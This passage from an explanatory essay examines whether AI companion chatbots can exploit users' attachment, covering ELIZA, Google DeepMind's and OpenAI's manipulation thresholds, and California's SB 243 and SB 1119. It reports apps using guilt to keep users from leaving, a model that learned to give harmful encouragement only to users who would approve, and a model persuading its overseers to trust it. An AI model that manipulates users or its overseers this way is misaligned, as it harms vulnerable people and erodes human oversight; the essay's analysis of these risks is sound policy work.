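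**Trust makes people easier to steer.** This step has the least direct evidence. It is plausible among humans, since romance fraudsters get people to send money to someone they have never met. But people can like a flatterer without doing anything for him, and the large persuasion experiments used chatbots that participants had no feelings for. A proper test would randomly assign people a warm or a cold companion for several months, then have both companions make the same request, such as to donate money or change a pension plan. The month-long trial's unpublished results on charitable giving may provide a first answer.

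**A system could exploit this.** Some companion apps have used guilt and curiosity to keep users talking when they try to say goodbye. In an experiment with simulated users, a small model learned to give harmful encouragement only to those who would approve of it. Neither result shows that a companion can persuade a user who loves it to hand over his savings.

Someone the user has never heard of could also exploit the bond after buying the app. Character.AI's owner is in bankruptcy proceedings, and in October 2026 a group of 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of the business. A buyer could acquire both what users confided and the characters they confided in. The company has voluntarily restricted what minors can do on the app, but the states worry that a new owner could lift those restrictions.

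### ELIZA and the objection from attachment

People responded emotionally to a computer program 60 years ago, which is the strongest reason to doubt that users' romances with AI show it has any special ability. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA searched a user's sentence for keywords and rearranged it according to simple rules. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", it could reply "Your boyfriend made you come here". When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, a clever choice because a therapist can answer almost anything with a question.

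Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, so she must have known it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. ELIZA could not understand anything she typed. If people will open up to a program like that, their attachment to a chatbot may show how readily people bond and very little about how well the chatbot understands them.

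This is a good objection to using romance as evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that ELIZA and Claude are equally good at keeping someone attached. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy for a conversation, which shows much less attachment than a marriage does, and a program with so few replies would probably have bored her within a week. Modern chatbots can remember a user's boyfriend's name and ask about him for a year. Some of the difference in attachment may well come from their better understanding, but a count of users in love can't show how much.

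The objection also offers little reassurance about manipulation, because exploiting a bond doesn't require insight either. If Weizenbaum had programmed ELIZA to ask every user for a dollar to continue after 20 exchanges, some of them would probably have paid. He would have made money from people's feelings, even though the program understood no more than before. A company could do the same by having a companion app send every user an identical message about how much it will miss them if they cancel.

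Insight would still make the exploitation more effective. A system that knew which users were loneliest could charge them more, or wait for a bad day before asking. ELIZA couldn't have thought of asking for the dollar. When a system has no insight, a person has to invent the trick, or training has to happen to produce it. An agent that plans might invent one itself, for a purpose its developers never considered.

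### Where Google and OpenAI draw the line

AI developers publish rules about which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its rules that September. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory and says it may change a lot.

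Before releasing a model that had reached the threshold, Google would have to produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. Google recommends less security against theft for such a model than for one that could automate AI research, because it thinks manipulation would cause harm more slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning is close to the sceptics' view that people adapt and push back.

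Google's threshold for manipulation is severe, large-scale harm, so ruining one person's life wouldn't meet it, though many small effects could in principle add up to enough harm to do so. For some other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, Google also has a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such level for manipulation.

Google's threshold doesn't fit influence over its own staff well. Google treats manipulation as misuse, in which people use a model against other people, and it requires misuse risks to be reviewed only before releases outside the company. A separate level covers models that might undermine human control, but Google defines it by whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. A model that openly persuaded its overseers to trust it wouldn't clearly fit either definition.

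OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of the main risks of its models, and its recent models had reached "medium" on its scale by the time it stopped evaluating them for this, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, tracks three areas of ability, including biology and chemistry, but not persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through measures such as its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

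The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI hadn't even included persuasion among the risks it planned to research further. A policy researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI has since partly reversed the decision, at least in its written policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with European and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. But the company sets risk levels only for the other three. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

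The main framework was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to a new model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework in August because of the model's hacking abilities, not because of persuasion.

There is a good argument for monitoring a chatbot after release, because its influence depends on how many people use it and what they talk about, and a test before release can't measure either. But monitoring mostly shows what a chatbot says, and the company would still need a control group to measure how much the chatbot influences people. Monitoring would also come too late if a model had already influenced the people who decided to release it.

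### California's companion chatbot laws

California has gone further than most governments in regulating relationships between people and chatbots. Its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition could cover general-purpose assistants as well as apps like Replika, but it excludes bots used only for customer service or office work.

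Under SB 243, companies have to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They also need a procedure to stop it from producing content that encourages suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and they must take steps against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured because a company broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not forbid a chatbot to romance or manipulate an adult.

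A second law, SB 1119, goes much further for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It bears the name of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT had given him advice on how to do it, and OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a user under 18:

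- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of their special relationship
- asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship going
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering the child excessively
- discouraging breaks.

By default, children will get no more than an hour per session and two hours a day, and the chatbot won't use earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent can change these settings. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

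The list closely follows the inference from attachment to manipulation, even though the evidence for that inference is still missing. A prosecutor won't have to prove that a simulated girlfriend changed what a boy did, only that the company failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the simulation. That makes the law easier to enforce than the EU's ban on manipulation, which requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The law may also prevent some harmless or helpful conversations, since a lonely teenager could benefit from a little encouragement to rely on a chatbot until he finds someone better.

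These duties don't start until 1 July 2027. The new law also deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors. Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the old requirement for break reminders appears to lapse six months before the new protections begin. The rules on suicide and on chatbots that might pass for human stay in force.

Adults gain very little from either law. From July 2027, a company will have to take steps to stop its chatbot from telling a 17-year-old in California that he must buy a subscription to keep his AI girlfriend. Neither law would stop the chatbot from telling the man with the curry the same thing if he lived there, unless the company chose not to check users' ages. It would then have to treat him as a child.
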